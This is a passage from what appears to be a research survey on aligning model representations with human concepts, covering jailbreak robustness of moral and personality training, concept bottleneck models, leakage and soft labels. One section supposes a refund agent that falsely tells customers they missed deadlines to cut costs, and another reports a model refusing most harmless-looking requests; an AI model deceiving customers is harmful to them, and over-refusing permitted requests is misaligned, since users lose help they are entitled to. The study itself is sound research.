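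Both kinds of training used the same human data, so extra information about morality cannot explain why they had opposite effects on robustness. The models with the larger gains in stated moral judgement were easier to attack, which shows that a model that gives better moral answers is not necessarily safer.

Part of the contrast between the two methods may have nothing to do with human-like categories. Further training on responses often weakens a model's existing safeguards, even when the new data are harmless, so the method that trains on responses may have reduced robustness. This would not explain why the other method improved it.

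The second explanation is that any training that spreads out a model's internal representations of harmful and harmless content might help, whether or not the arrangement is human-like. The best test would be to repeat the training with shuffled annotations, or with the correct categories but random typicality. If the gains disappeared, that would indicate that the human structure had caused them. The annotations also represent a typical judgement, although people disagree about many moral questions.

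### Similar gains without human similarity judgements

Several methods improve robustness by changing representations without using human judgements of similarity or typicality. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to move its representations of harmful inputs away from those of benign ones, using triplets much like the odd-one-out questions in vision research. The method made several models more resistant to attacks without reducing their ordinary performance. It needs labels that distinguish harmful inputs from benign ones, but no information about how people see the relations between cases. This lends plausibility to the second alternative explanation for the result by Li, Teng and colleagues.

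Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, copied similarity structure from one network to another. They trained a student network to do its own task while matching the teacher's pattern of similarities:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\left(1 - \frac{\lVert V^\top U \rVert_F^2}{\lVert U^\top U \rVert_F\, \lVert V^\top V \rVert_F}\right)$$

$U$ and $V$ hold the teacher's and student's vectors for the same batch of inputs, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two aims. The fraction is centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of similarity that equals 1 when the two networks have the same similarity structure. The networks can differ in size, design and the task they learned.

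In the main experiments, small image classifiers trained to handle 15 kinds of image damage served as teachers for larger or less robust classifiers, which were trained only on clean images. Training one student to copy its teacher's similarity structure raised its accuracy on a mixture of clean and damaged images from 54.5% to 59.0%, while copying the teacher's raw activity raised it only to 54.9%. The similarity structure therefore seems to carry some of the robustness, as we would expect if the argument for representational alignment is right.

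But the teachers were useful because they were robust, and nobody had made them human-like. Three properties explained up to 85% of the variation in success over 400 pairings of teacher and student: how relevant the teacher's representations were to the student's task, how well they supported the desired behaviour, and whether they contained knowledge the student lacked. Pogoncheff and Beyeler later reported that the method also improves safety in language models when combined with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

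Another approach trains a model's character. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) used 66 short statements adapted from psychologists' personality questionnaires. The model learned to agree with 45 of them, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with the other 21, which expressed traits such as malice. The researchers altered the model's internal vectors in whatever way would most change its answer, and trained it to give the right answer anyway. Earlier methods applied the same technique to 150,000 or more examples, including explicit refusals of harmful requests.

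The table compares results on two models. The second column gives the average success rate across six kinds of attack, and the third gives accuracy on school mathematics problems, as a check on general ability.

| Model and training | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 20.8 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3, refusal training | 1.3 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3, personality training | 2.3 | 73.7 |
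| Llama 2, original | 17.2 | 24.4 |
| Llama 2, refusal training | 0.2 | 7.7 |
| Llama 2, personality training | 14.3 | 24.3 |

On Llama 3, personality training gave nearly as much protection as refusal training and reduced the model's abilities far less. It barely helped on Llama 2. A stronger setting protected Llama 2 better, but the model then performed worse on ordinary requests.

None of the 66 statements mentions a harmful request, so the model must already have associated a careful and cooperative character with refusing such requests. This is some of the better evidence for Wentworth's idea that brief training can activate a concept the model has learned from human text. Reversing the targets, so that the model agreed with the bad traits, raised one attack's success rate from the original 26% to 38% but lowered another's from 27% to 20%, so whether the traits are good or bad does not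 fully explain the results.

What the model learned also differs from the human concept of harm. In one test, it refused 97.3% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 99.6% after refusal training. A person who understood harm would answer most of these requests. The model seems to have learned to be wary of anything that resembles danger, although Le and colleagues present the lower refusal rate as better calibration. A follow-up, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), reduced the success rate of attacks to near zero in three families of models, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Nobody has yet tested whether so few statements are enough for larger models.

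### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

Most of these studies measure a model's stated judgements about actions, or whether it refuses requests. Models increasingly act on their own, and their actions may not follow those judgements.

Suppose a company has a model handle refunds and tells it to keep costs down. The model starts falsely telling customers that they have missed a deadline, yet when asked separately whether it is wrong to mislead customers in this way, it answers that it is. Such a model would have the relevant concept and could apply it to the case, but its judgement would not control its behaviour.

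This could happen for at least two reasons. The model might represent the harm while it is acting but give it too little weight, or it might be so focused on its task that the concept never becomes active. The second possibility is realistic, since the overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models can fail to identify situations in which human values are violated. Developers would need to strengthen the link between the concept and the choice of action in the first case, and to make the model consider whether its action is harmful in the second. To help distinguish the two, researchers could compare the model's internal moral directions during the task with those recorded when it answers the separate question.

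Conduct under pressure can also improve while stated judgements get worse. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) tested models that had learned ethical behaviour through reinforcement learning. When the models acted as agents, attacks lowered the ethical score of an untrained model with 27 billion parameters by 0.162 on average, and that of one trained version by only 0.031. But moral training reduced the model's accuracy on the ETHICS questions from 78.0% to 66.5%. As in the experiment by Li, Teng and colleagues, the model that was less reliable under pressure would have scored higher on a test of moral knowledge.

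Further training may also change any link between a model's moral concepts and its behaviour. Yu and colleagues found that instruction tuning made Qwen models two to four times less responsive to steering along moral directions, but made Llama-3.1-8B more than three times as responsive. *Do No Harm* reports that steering moral features worked less well on Llama 3.3 than on Llama 3.1. Developers therefore need to retest an intervention on each new version of a model.

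Training a model on a narrow task can even make it misbehave in many unrelated areas. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* investigated the source of such failures by removing selected weights from models. It found that models produce many kinds of harmful content using the same compact set of weights, which is separate from the weights behind harmless abilities. If that set is also separate from the weights a model uses to recognise harm, training the model to recognise harm as people do could leave its capacity to cause harm unchanged.

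## Reading and correcting a model through human concepts

Probes can find moral concepts that a language model does not use. One way to avoid this problem is to build a model that must compute its answer from named human concepts, such as "bone spur" or "striped chest", so that a person can read and correct them. The alternative is to train a model in the usual way and look for human concepts inside it afterwards, but this approach depends on how human-like the model already is.

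### From input to concepts to answer

The standard design comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, who revived an idea from earlier work on recognising faces and animals. A network $g$ takes an input $x$, such as an X-ray of a knee, and predicts a list of concepts that people have chosen, such as how narrow the joint space is. A second and usually much smaller model $f$ sees only those predictions, $\hat{c}$, and gives the answer, here the severity of arthritis:

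$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x))$$

In a concept intervention, a person corrects a predicted concept and $f$ recomputes the answer. Suppose $f$ tells two species of sparrow apart with the rule

$$P(\text{Savannah sparrow}) = \sigma(3\,\hat{c}_{\text{striped chest}} - 2\,\hat{c}_{\text{warm eyebrow}} - 1)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If $g$ misses the stripes on a Savannah sparrow and gives both concepts a value of 0.1, the model puts the probability of the right species at 29%. A birdwatcher who sees the stripes changes the first value to 1, and the probability rises to 86%.

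Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concept labels that people supplied, and $f$ learns to predict the answer from those same labels, so $f$ never encounters $g$'s mistakes. In sequential training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from $g$'s predictions. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

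where $L_Y$ measures errors in the answer, $L_C$ measures errors in the concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

They used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts graded by radiologists, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The X-ray column below gives the root mean square error on a 0-to-3 severity scale. For the last column, they trained the models on birds pasted onto backgrounds that matched the species, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test.

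| Training | X-ray error | Birds misidentified (%) | Birds misidentified, new backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 | 48.2 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 | 49.6 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 | 48.2 |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5 | 62.7 |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays and, with joint training, reduced it only slightly on the birds. It also made the models more robust to new backgrounds. Several species share each attribute, so the network learns "black wing" from birds on many backgrounds and is less likely to rely on the background. The models still misidentified nearly half the birds on new backgrounds, and Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily make a model more robust.

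Interventions also helped on the X-rays, where correcting two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models improved substantially too, but only after corrections to several groups of attributes. The independently trained models did best once all the concepts were correct, because $f$ had learned from correct concepts. In one joint model whose training gave the concepts too little weight, corrections slightly increased the error.

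These gains came from simulations in which a program filled in the recorded value of each concept, so the simulated expert was never wrong or unsure and never missed an error.

### Concepts with more than one number

A list of concepts rarely contains everything the answer depends on. If two species differ only in a feature that nobody listed, a strict bottleneck cannot distinguish them. A hybrid model, which adds unlabelled units to the bottleneck, can restore accuracy. But $f$ can then rely heavily on those units, so correcting the named concepts has less effect.

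Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, tried to avoid this trade-off by replacing each concept's single number with a vector. For every input, the network computes one vector for the concept being present, $\hat{c}_i^+$, and one for its being absent, $\hat{c}_i^-$. It also estimates the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

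$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\, \hat{c}_i^+ + (1-\hat{p}_i)\, \hat{c}_i^-$$

If the network gives a probability of 0.1 to a concept that is present, a person can set that probability to 1, and $f$ then receives only the "present" vector. The researchers also corrected random concepts during training so that $f$ learned to respond to corrections. They report that these models were at least competitive in accuracy with networks that use no concepts, and gained more from corrections than ordinary bottleneck models did.

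However, the extra room makes the concepts harder to read. A person sees "striped chest: 0.9", while $f$ receives a vector that varies from picture to picture and may carry much other information about the bird. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that concept embedding models may therefore be less interpretable than the simpler models they were meant to improve on.

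Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so researchers now also use language models to propose concepts and vision-language models to detect them in images. This makes the method practical for many more tasks. But without human labels, it is harder to check whether a value called "striped chest" tracks striped chests.

### How a concept can have a human name without a human meaning

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, gave a simple demonstration of concept leakage, in which a concept's value carries information other than the named concept. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The researchers removed every four and five from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no", and a model that used only the concepts could do no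 better than guess.

They trained the concept network first, without any information about the task, and then trained a second network to predict odd or even from its outputs. The second network was right 69% of the time, which was possible because the concept network's outputs were probabilities. A nine looks somewhat like a four and a zero does not, so the concept network might output a 0.2 probability of "four" for a nine and 0.001 for a zero. A person reads both values as "not a four", but the second network can use the difference between them to identify the digit.

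Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing from the list and the two parts learn together. Mahinpei and colleagues made up a task in which the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, but they put only two of the concepts on the list. They scored the model by its chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The true values of the two listed concepts allow a score of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so it must have passed information about the third concept through the other two.

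People can misinterpret such a model. If the value labeled "increased tremors" strongly predicts Parkinson's disease, a doctor might conclude that tremors matter a great deal, when the value could represent some other sign of the disease.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same problem in the knee X-rays. They trained models with a single concept in the bottleneck. Predicting severity from the true value of one concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they achieved with all ten concepts, so the bottleneck was carrying information about severity beyond the named concept. Independently trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, about the same as predicting from the concept's true value.

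A model's prediction of a concept can also depend on the wrong part of the picture. Margeloiu and colleagues made heat maps of the pixels that most affected each concept in the bird models. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. The researchers caution that the mapping methods may not suit this kind of model, but the labelling offers a simple explanation. Koh and colleagues had given all training photographs of a species the same attributes, even when the relevant part was hidden. A network could therefore recognise the species from the whole bird and infer its leg colour without using the part of the image that shows the leg. Such a network would score well on ordinary birds but fail on one with unusual legs, where a correct reading of the concept would be most useful.

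More generally, when two concepts almost always occur together in the training data, the network can predict one from the other, and its accuracy on each will not reveal this. If a person then intervenes to correct only one of the two, $f$ receives a combination that may never have appeared in training, and its answer may be unreliable.

### How well the remedies work

Concepts can still leak information if each one is rounded to 0 or 1 before being passed to $f$. Rounding removes the fine differences in probability, so that a nine and a zero both count as "not a four", but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about the input. They also tried adding an unlabelled unit to capture the missing third concept, but the unit did not reliably learn it. Training a model to make its concepts uncorrelated did not work either,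 because uncorrelated values can still carry information about each other.

Independent training prevents $f$ from learning to use leaked information, but somewhat reduces accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead limits which concepts may influence each other and the answer, and reports that this reduces leakage. It measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond what the true concepts would allow. A model that leaks but otherwise performs poorly can therefore appear not to leak.

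Scores for leakage can mislead in other ways. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs trained on automatically discovered concepts. One measure was leakage, or how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. A concept embedding model scored 0.098 and a plain bottleneck model 0.052, which supports the worry about vectors, though each figure comes from a single training run. An energy-based model scored only 0.002, but only because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model uses its concepts to predict the answer.

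Some researchers now accept leakage and try to make it harmless. Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that extra information need not interfere with interventions. He proposes that the model keep all the input information relevant to the answer and confine information about each named concept to that concept's own part of the representation.

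Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proved that these conditions are not enough. Even when a model meets the second condition exactly and comes arbitrarily close to meeting the first, correcting a concept can increase the model's error by any amount. Suppose a hybrid model often misses striped chests in dim photographs, and its unlabelled units record that a photograph is dim. During training, $f$ can learn to compensate by classifying "no stripes, dim" as a Savannah sparrow. When a person correctly adds the stripes, $f$ receives "stripes, dim", a combination that was rare in training, and may give the wrong species.

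The risk is greatest when a person corrects only some of the concepts, which is the normal case in practice. Training a model to do well once all its concepts are correct does not rule out trouble on the way there. Verghese and colleagues therefore added a penalty for each correction that makes the answer worse:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big[\max(\ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S,\ 0)\big]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the model's loss after a person has corrected the set of concepts $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. The penalty is zero when the next correction does not make the answer worse. The method samples sets at random because there are too many to check them all.

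They tested this on the bird photographs with 80 lists of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. With training aimed only at the fully corrected state, the model's average loss rose above its uncorrected level at some point in 91.2% of the orders. The new penalty reduced this to 51.4%. Accuracy was about 78% with either method.

Half of the orders still produced an increase, but most of the increases were tiny. The average of the largest increases fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. These averages could still hide individual birds for which a correction did real damage, so a doctor using such a model would want to know how often a correct intervention turns a right answer into a wrong one. Harm was also more common when the list of concepts left out more of what the answer depended on, so a better list may be as valuable as a better training method.

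### Whether concepts help people make decisions

All the interventions so far were simulated. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested real users, with a final sample of 705 people across two studies. In one study, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they distinguished two species of sparrow, using features such as a striped chest. Each person received one of four kinds of support and judged ten items, eight of which the model got right. The table shows how often participants were correct.

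| Support from the model | Emails (%) | Sparrows (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Answer only | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and concepts that users could change | 83 | 83 |

On the emails, all three kinds of support helped about equally. On the sparrows, only the two groups that saw the concepts did significantly better than people working alone, but neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the answer. The concepts therefore added at most a few points, and people with full support were only slightly more accurate than the model by itself, at 80%.

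One result was a clear sign that concepts can protect people from a model's mistakes. When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% of those who saw only its answer. Overseers need a similar ability to judge correctly when a model is wrong. However, the group that could also change the concepts did not show a significant advantage of this kind, and neither group did on the sparrows.

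People intervened much less than researchers assume in simulations. They changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts on the sparrows and 22% on the emails, and over a third of those who could change concepts never did. Without these inactive users, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, just significantly better than with the answer only ($p = 0.049$). But those who intervened may have been more attentive. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out inactive users made no difference on the emails, which makes attentiveness less likely to be the whole explanation but does not rule it out.

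The studies give modest support to the idea that named concepts help people, mainly when the concepts are easy to see and the task is unfamiliar. They did not vary how human-like the concepts were. To test whether that matters, one could show some participants a model whose "striped chest" concept responds to the bird's chest, and others an equally accurate model whose "striped chest" concept responds to the whole bird.

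### The dimensions behind an ordinary network's choices

Most models have no bottleneck of named concepts, so researchers have to look for concepts after training. Koh and colleagues trained probes to recover the bird attributes from a standard network, and the probes were wrong about 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Even with an accurate probe, a user would still not know how to change one concept inside the network without changing the others.

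Instead of searching for concepts chosen in advance, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, asked which properties explain a network's own similarity judgements. They treated VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, like a participant in the odd-one-out task. It made 20 million choices among photographs of the THINGS objects. The researchers then fitted the same statistical model to its choices and to the human ones. The model gives each object $i$ a weight $w_{id}$ on each of a few dozen dimensions $d$, and calculates the similarity of two objects as

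$$S_{ij} = \sum_d w_{id}\, w_{jd}$$

The weights cannot be negative and most are close to zero, so only a few properties describe each object. An apple, for instance, might have high weights on dimensions for food, redness and roundness. The method found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

Many of the network's dimensions were easy to name, such as "food-related", "round" or "green". The usual checks seemed to confirm the names. Heat maps highlighted sensible parts of the photographs, images generated to score highly on a dimension matched its name, and changing an object's colour, shape or background mostly had the expected effect.

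The comparison with people showed that some of these names overstated how well the network's dimensions matched human concepts. The "animal" dimension gave low values to some animals and high values to cages, mesh and natural objects. The "string" dimension included things that were thin and curvy but were not string. A researcher who looked only at the highest-scoring pictures would have missed this, because those pictures did show animals and string.

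People's dimensions were mostly semantic, describing what an object is or is for, while the network's were more often visual or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same pattern, though it was weaker in CLIP. To find out which dimension mattered most for a choice, the researchers removed one dimension at a time and measured how much the probability of that choice changed. In a sizeable share of cases, the network and people picked the same odd one out for different reasons. Their similarity tables correlated at 0.55 overall, but these differences can't be seen from that figure.

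Two members of the laboratory, who did not know which dimensions came from people, also rated how interpretable each one was. Dimensions that they could not interpret accounted for 3.8% of the variance in the human data and 8.0% in VGG-16's. The share was higher in all five networks than in the human data. This fits the idea that more human-like dimensions are easier for people to understand, but the gap is small, and naming a dimension is a weak test of understanding because people can confidently choose a name that doesn't fit, as the "animal" dimension shows.

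### Whether more human-like networks are easier to understand

A better test is whether an explanation lets people predict what a network will do. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran this test on 767 units from nine vision models. Participants saw images that made a unit respond strongly and others that made it respond weakly. They then predicted which of two new photographs would produce the stronger response. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers, about 76,000 of which passed the quality checks.

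When shown real photographs as examples, people predicted correctly about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models, and models trained on more data, were no easier to predict than GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old. Artificial images designed to excite a unit helped less than photographs. This was true even for a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, although the artificial images helped more with that network than with the ordinary version of it.

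Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether models that make more human-like decisions are easier to interpret. They reasoned that such models may rely on features that people recognise. However, models that ranked higher on a benchmark of human-like decisions had units that were no easier to predict.

This is the only result here that compares a measure of human likeness with people's measured understanding, and it is negative but not decisive. A comparison of nine models with similar scores could detect only a strong relation, and human-like decisions do not guarantee human-like representations. A network may also spread a concept over many units, so that no single unit is easy to read. The AligNet networks would allow a fairer test because each exists in versions from before and after training on human similarity judgements. Researchers could give people the same task on both versions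 and see whether their predictions are better for the later one.

Even the 80% figure overstates how interpretable the models are, because the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When the researchers repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, people's accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the examples were artificial images. People had understood a unit's extreme responses but not its usual behavior. This seriously limits how well anyone could oversee a model by inspecting such units, since most of the inputs a model receives in use are not extreme.

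### Transferring labels from one language model to another

Finding and labelling concepts separately in every new language model is expensive. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, proposed doing it once and transferring the results. Their "atlas" is a set of about 16,000 features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from a small model, Gemma 2 2B, each with a short description such as "chess-related terminology". To connect another model to the atlas, they ran the same texts through both and looked for the rotation that best matches one set of activity to the other:

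$$\min_T \lVert A_s - A_c T^\top \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad T T^\top = I$$

$A_s$ holds the new model's activity on each text, and $A_c$ holds the atlas features' activity on the same texts. The condition on $T$ rules out stretching, so the method works well only if the two models already arrange texts in similar ways. Puri and colleagues cite the Platonic representation hypothesis as a reason to expect this similarity.

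The mapping preserved much of what the atlas features represented. To find a concept such as chess in the new model, a researcher translates its atlas feature into that model's space and looks for units that point the same way. In a test on 454 units in one layer of a Llama model, all with descriptions that had passed a reliability check, this search nearly always ranked the right unit first. The translated features could also steer what a model wrote. However often a model mentions a concept without steering, a score of 100 means that it mentions the concept in every text with steering. Based on a language model's ratings, GPT-2 scored 24, and the Llama model scored 85 when the researchers steered several layers at once.

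The match was much less precise for individual features. The researchers ranked texts by how strongly each one activated a translated feature, then checked whether the texts that activated the original feature came first. The models scored between 0.36 and 0.49 on a measure of precision where random ordering gives 0.05 and a perfect match gives 1. This is far better than chance, but a user who reads the transferred label as an exact description of the new model would often be wrong.

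This method works because two models resemble each other, not because a model resembles people. The human concepts come in through the labels, and automated methods wrote most of those. An incorrect label in the atlas carries over to every model connected to it. The supposedly moral features that Liga and colleagues examined show that this risk is real.

Puri and colleagues tested the mapping, but they did not test their assumption that people would understand a model better once its features had labels. The prediction task that Zimmermann and colleagues used could test this. If people who read the transferred labels could predict which of two new texts would activate a feature more strongly, including texts that activate it only moderately, that would be evidence that the labels help people understand the model.

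## Matching human uncertainty about labels and concepts

Most tests of concept interventions use simulated experts who are never unsure. Real people often are, for example when a branch hides a bird's tail or a shadow on an X-ray might be a lesion.

This uncertainty is part of how people organise concepts. Someone who knows what cats and dogs are also knows that a blurred photograph of a small furry animal could show either, but not a lorry. A hard label assigns the photograph to only one category, so labelling it "cat" rules out a dog as completely as a lorry. A model trained on hard labels learns to be as certain about a borderline cat as about an obvious one.

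A soft label spreads probability over the options. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, describes two ways to make one. Label smoothing takes a fixed share $s$ of the probability and spreads it evenly over all $K$ categories:

$$q_k = (1-s)\,y_k + \frac{s}{K}$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled category and 0 for the others. With ten categories and $s = 0.1$, every "cat" label becomes 91% cat and 1% each of the other nine categories, so a lorry is as likely as a dog. The more expensive method is to ask several people to label each photograph. If 30 out of 50 say "cat" and 20 say "dog", the label is 60% cat and 40% dog. Both methods discourage overconfidence, but only the second uses information about human concepts. If smoothing worked equally well, the benefit of soft labels would not depend on matching human uncertainty.

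### The CIFAR-10H experiments

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected human soft labels for the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. The images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, which helped because people rarely disagree about clear pictures. The dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgements from 2,571 participants, or about 51 per photograph. Most of the uncertainty is in about 30% of the photographs.

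The researchers trained eight network designs on these photographs, using either hard labels or soft labels from humans. On 50,000 other CIFAR-10 photographs, the human soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a more difficult set, which counted ibexes and gazelles as deer, and zebras as horses, they raised it from 49.4% to 51.4%.

The networks' confidence changed much more. Cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the right answer a low probability, fell by 29% on the CIFAR-10 photographs and by 38% on the harder set. Networks trained on human labels were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

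The evidence on attacks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Peterson and colleagues first used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which alters an image in a single step along the gradient. Training on human labels improved accuracy under this attack in five of the eight designs, in one case from 17% to 29%, and cut cross-entropy to about half that of networks trained on hard labels. Against PGD, which repeats this step, accuracy fell to 1% with human labels and 0% with hard ones. The attack took more steps to raise the loss of the networks trained on human labels, but at 1% accuracy they were not robust in any useful sense.

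Label smoothing has had similar effects without any human data. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported better resistance to FGSM and three other attacks. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) suggests that this is because a network can match a hard label exactly only by making its score for the right category infinitely higher than the rest, whereas a smoothed label requires only a finite gap. In the example above, that gap is $\ln(0.91/0.01) \approx 4.5$. The same paper notes an earlier result on ImageNet in which a little smoothing made a model about 1% less robust.

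Label smoothing adds almost no robustness when combined with adversarial training, an effective defence. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested five amounts of smoothing in this setting. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 50.3% and 51.3%, compared with 50.8% without smoothing.

### Entering a probability instead of a yes or no

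People can be uncertain about concepts as well as labels. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied concept interventions in which a person replaces the model's probability for a concept with their own probability, rather than with 0 or 1.

Suppose a model uses two concepts, $a$ and $b$, and computes the probability of a disease as

$$P = \sigma(-2 + 3a + 2b)$$

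where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The model predicts $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.9$. An expert then looks at $a$:

| Expert's view of $a$ | Value entered | Probability of disease (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.2 (the model's own) | 60 |
| Certainly present | 1 | 94 |
| 60% sure it is present | 0.6 | 83 |
| Certainly absent | 0 | 45 |

The unsure expert moves the model's answer in the right direction, and by less than the certain expert does, but the answer still moves too far. An expert who is 60% sure that $a$ is present thinks it is either present or absent, not partly present. Weighting the model's answers for those two cases by the expert's confidence gives $0.6 \times 94\% + 0.4 \times 45\% \approx 75\%$, which is lower than the model's 83%.

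A more flexible network may do much worse. Suppose training had instead produced

$$P = \sigma\big(-2 + 3a + 2b - 12a(1-a)\big)$$

The extra term is zero whenever $a$ is 0 or 1, so this formula and the original fit training data with only those values equally well. But if the expert enters 0.6 for $a$, the probability of disease falls to 22%, lower than if the expert had ruled $a$ out. When both parts of a concept model learn together, the second part receives some intermediate values, but training pushes them towards 0 and 1.

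Intermediate values also leave more room for leakage, but *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that yes-or-no concepts discard information that probabilities carry.

### Simulated doubt about digits and X-rays

Collins and colleagues began with UMNIST, a dataset in which they could control the uncertainty. Each item consists of ten handwritten digits, each a zero or a one, and the task is to count the ones. Each digit is a concept. The researchers drew its value at random, between 0 and $\delta$ for a zero and between $1-\delta$ and 1 for a one. They blended each digit's image to match, so a zero with a value of 0.3 became a mixture of 70% zero and 30% one.

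They tested plain concept bottleneck models and concept embedding models. Models trained on concept labels without uncertainty benefited much less from uncertain corrections than from certain ones, even when the uncertainty was low. The decline was especially sharp for the embedding models at $\delta = 0.6$.

When $\delta$ is below 0.5, every zero has a value below 0.5 and every one has a value above it, so rounding always recovers the correct digit. The models therefore had all the information they needed about the corrected digits and failed to use it, although the blended pictures may also have made the uncorrected digits harder to read. At $\delta = 0.6$, one value in six falls on the wrong side of 0.5, so some of the decline at that level was unavoidable.

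Training on uncertain concepts restored much of the benefit, even when the amount of uncertainty differed between training and testing. Embedding models trained with $\delta$ at 0.2 or 0.4 performed better at test values of 0.4 and 0.6 than models trained without uncertainty. Too much uncertainty in training was harmful, partly because softer labels in this dataset are also less informative, and at $\delta = 1$ the values are pure noise.

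When the models had only half of the concepts during training, corrections lowered the accuracy of the plain bottleneck models, and uncertain corrections lowered it further. The embedding models did better in this setting, which is closer to real use.

CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, provided a more realistic test. The task was to predict one of its 14 concepts, "no finding", from the other 13. Simulated uncertainty again made corrections less useful, and training with that uncertainty again helped.

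About 5% of CheXpert's annotations carry a real "uncertain" mark. When the researchers entered these marks as 0 during interventions, the models could not distinguish "uncertain" from "absent" and did worse than when the marks had a value above 0. Including the marks in training made little difference, probably because they are rare. The benefit during interventions may be partly built into the task, since an X-ray with a possible lesion is less likely to count as "no finding". Some marks may also reflect errors in extracting the annotations rather than a doctor's doubt.

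### Turning "probably" into a number

The bird photographs in the earlier studies of concept models come from a dataset called CUB, which also records how certain its annotators were. Most of those studies ignored this information. The annotators described 28 features of each bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and marked each answer "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". A concept model needs numbers, so Collins and colleagues had to choose numerical values for words such as "probably".

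The researchers varied the probability they assigned to "probably" and measured how well embedding models trained on certain concepts identified the species after corrections. The choice of probability sometimes changed the results dramatically. It mattered both when they corrected concepts in random order and when they followed an idealised policy that used the right answer to pick the most helpful correction each time.

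The mark also does not show which alternatives the annotator had in mind. Someone who answers "probably dagger-shaped" about a beak may be hesitating only between dagger-shaped and pointed, which the researchers call narrow uncertainty, or may have no clear idea of the shape, which they call broad. Treating the uncertainty as broad could make the corrections much less useful.

One reason is that the broad reading can give the model a description that no real bird could fit. If "probably" means 70%, this reading assigns 0.7 to dagger-shaped and 0.3 to each of the eight other beak shapes. These values add up to 3.1, but they should add up to 1 because a beak has only one shape.

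Averaging the annotations across all the birds in a species worked much better than using one person's annotations of one photograph. The averages are less noisy, but they are also the same for every photograph of a species, which gives the model an advantage that a real user could not. Someone looking at a bird with a hidden tail would already have to know the species to enter its average annotation for the tail.

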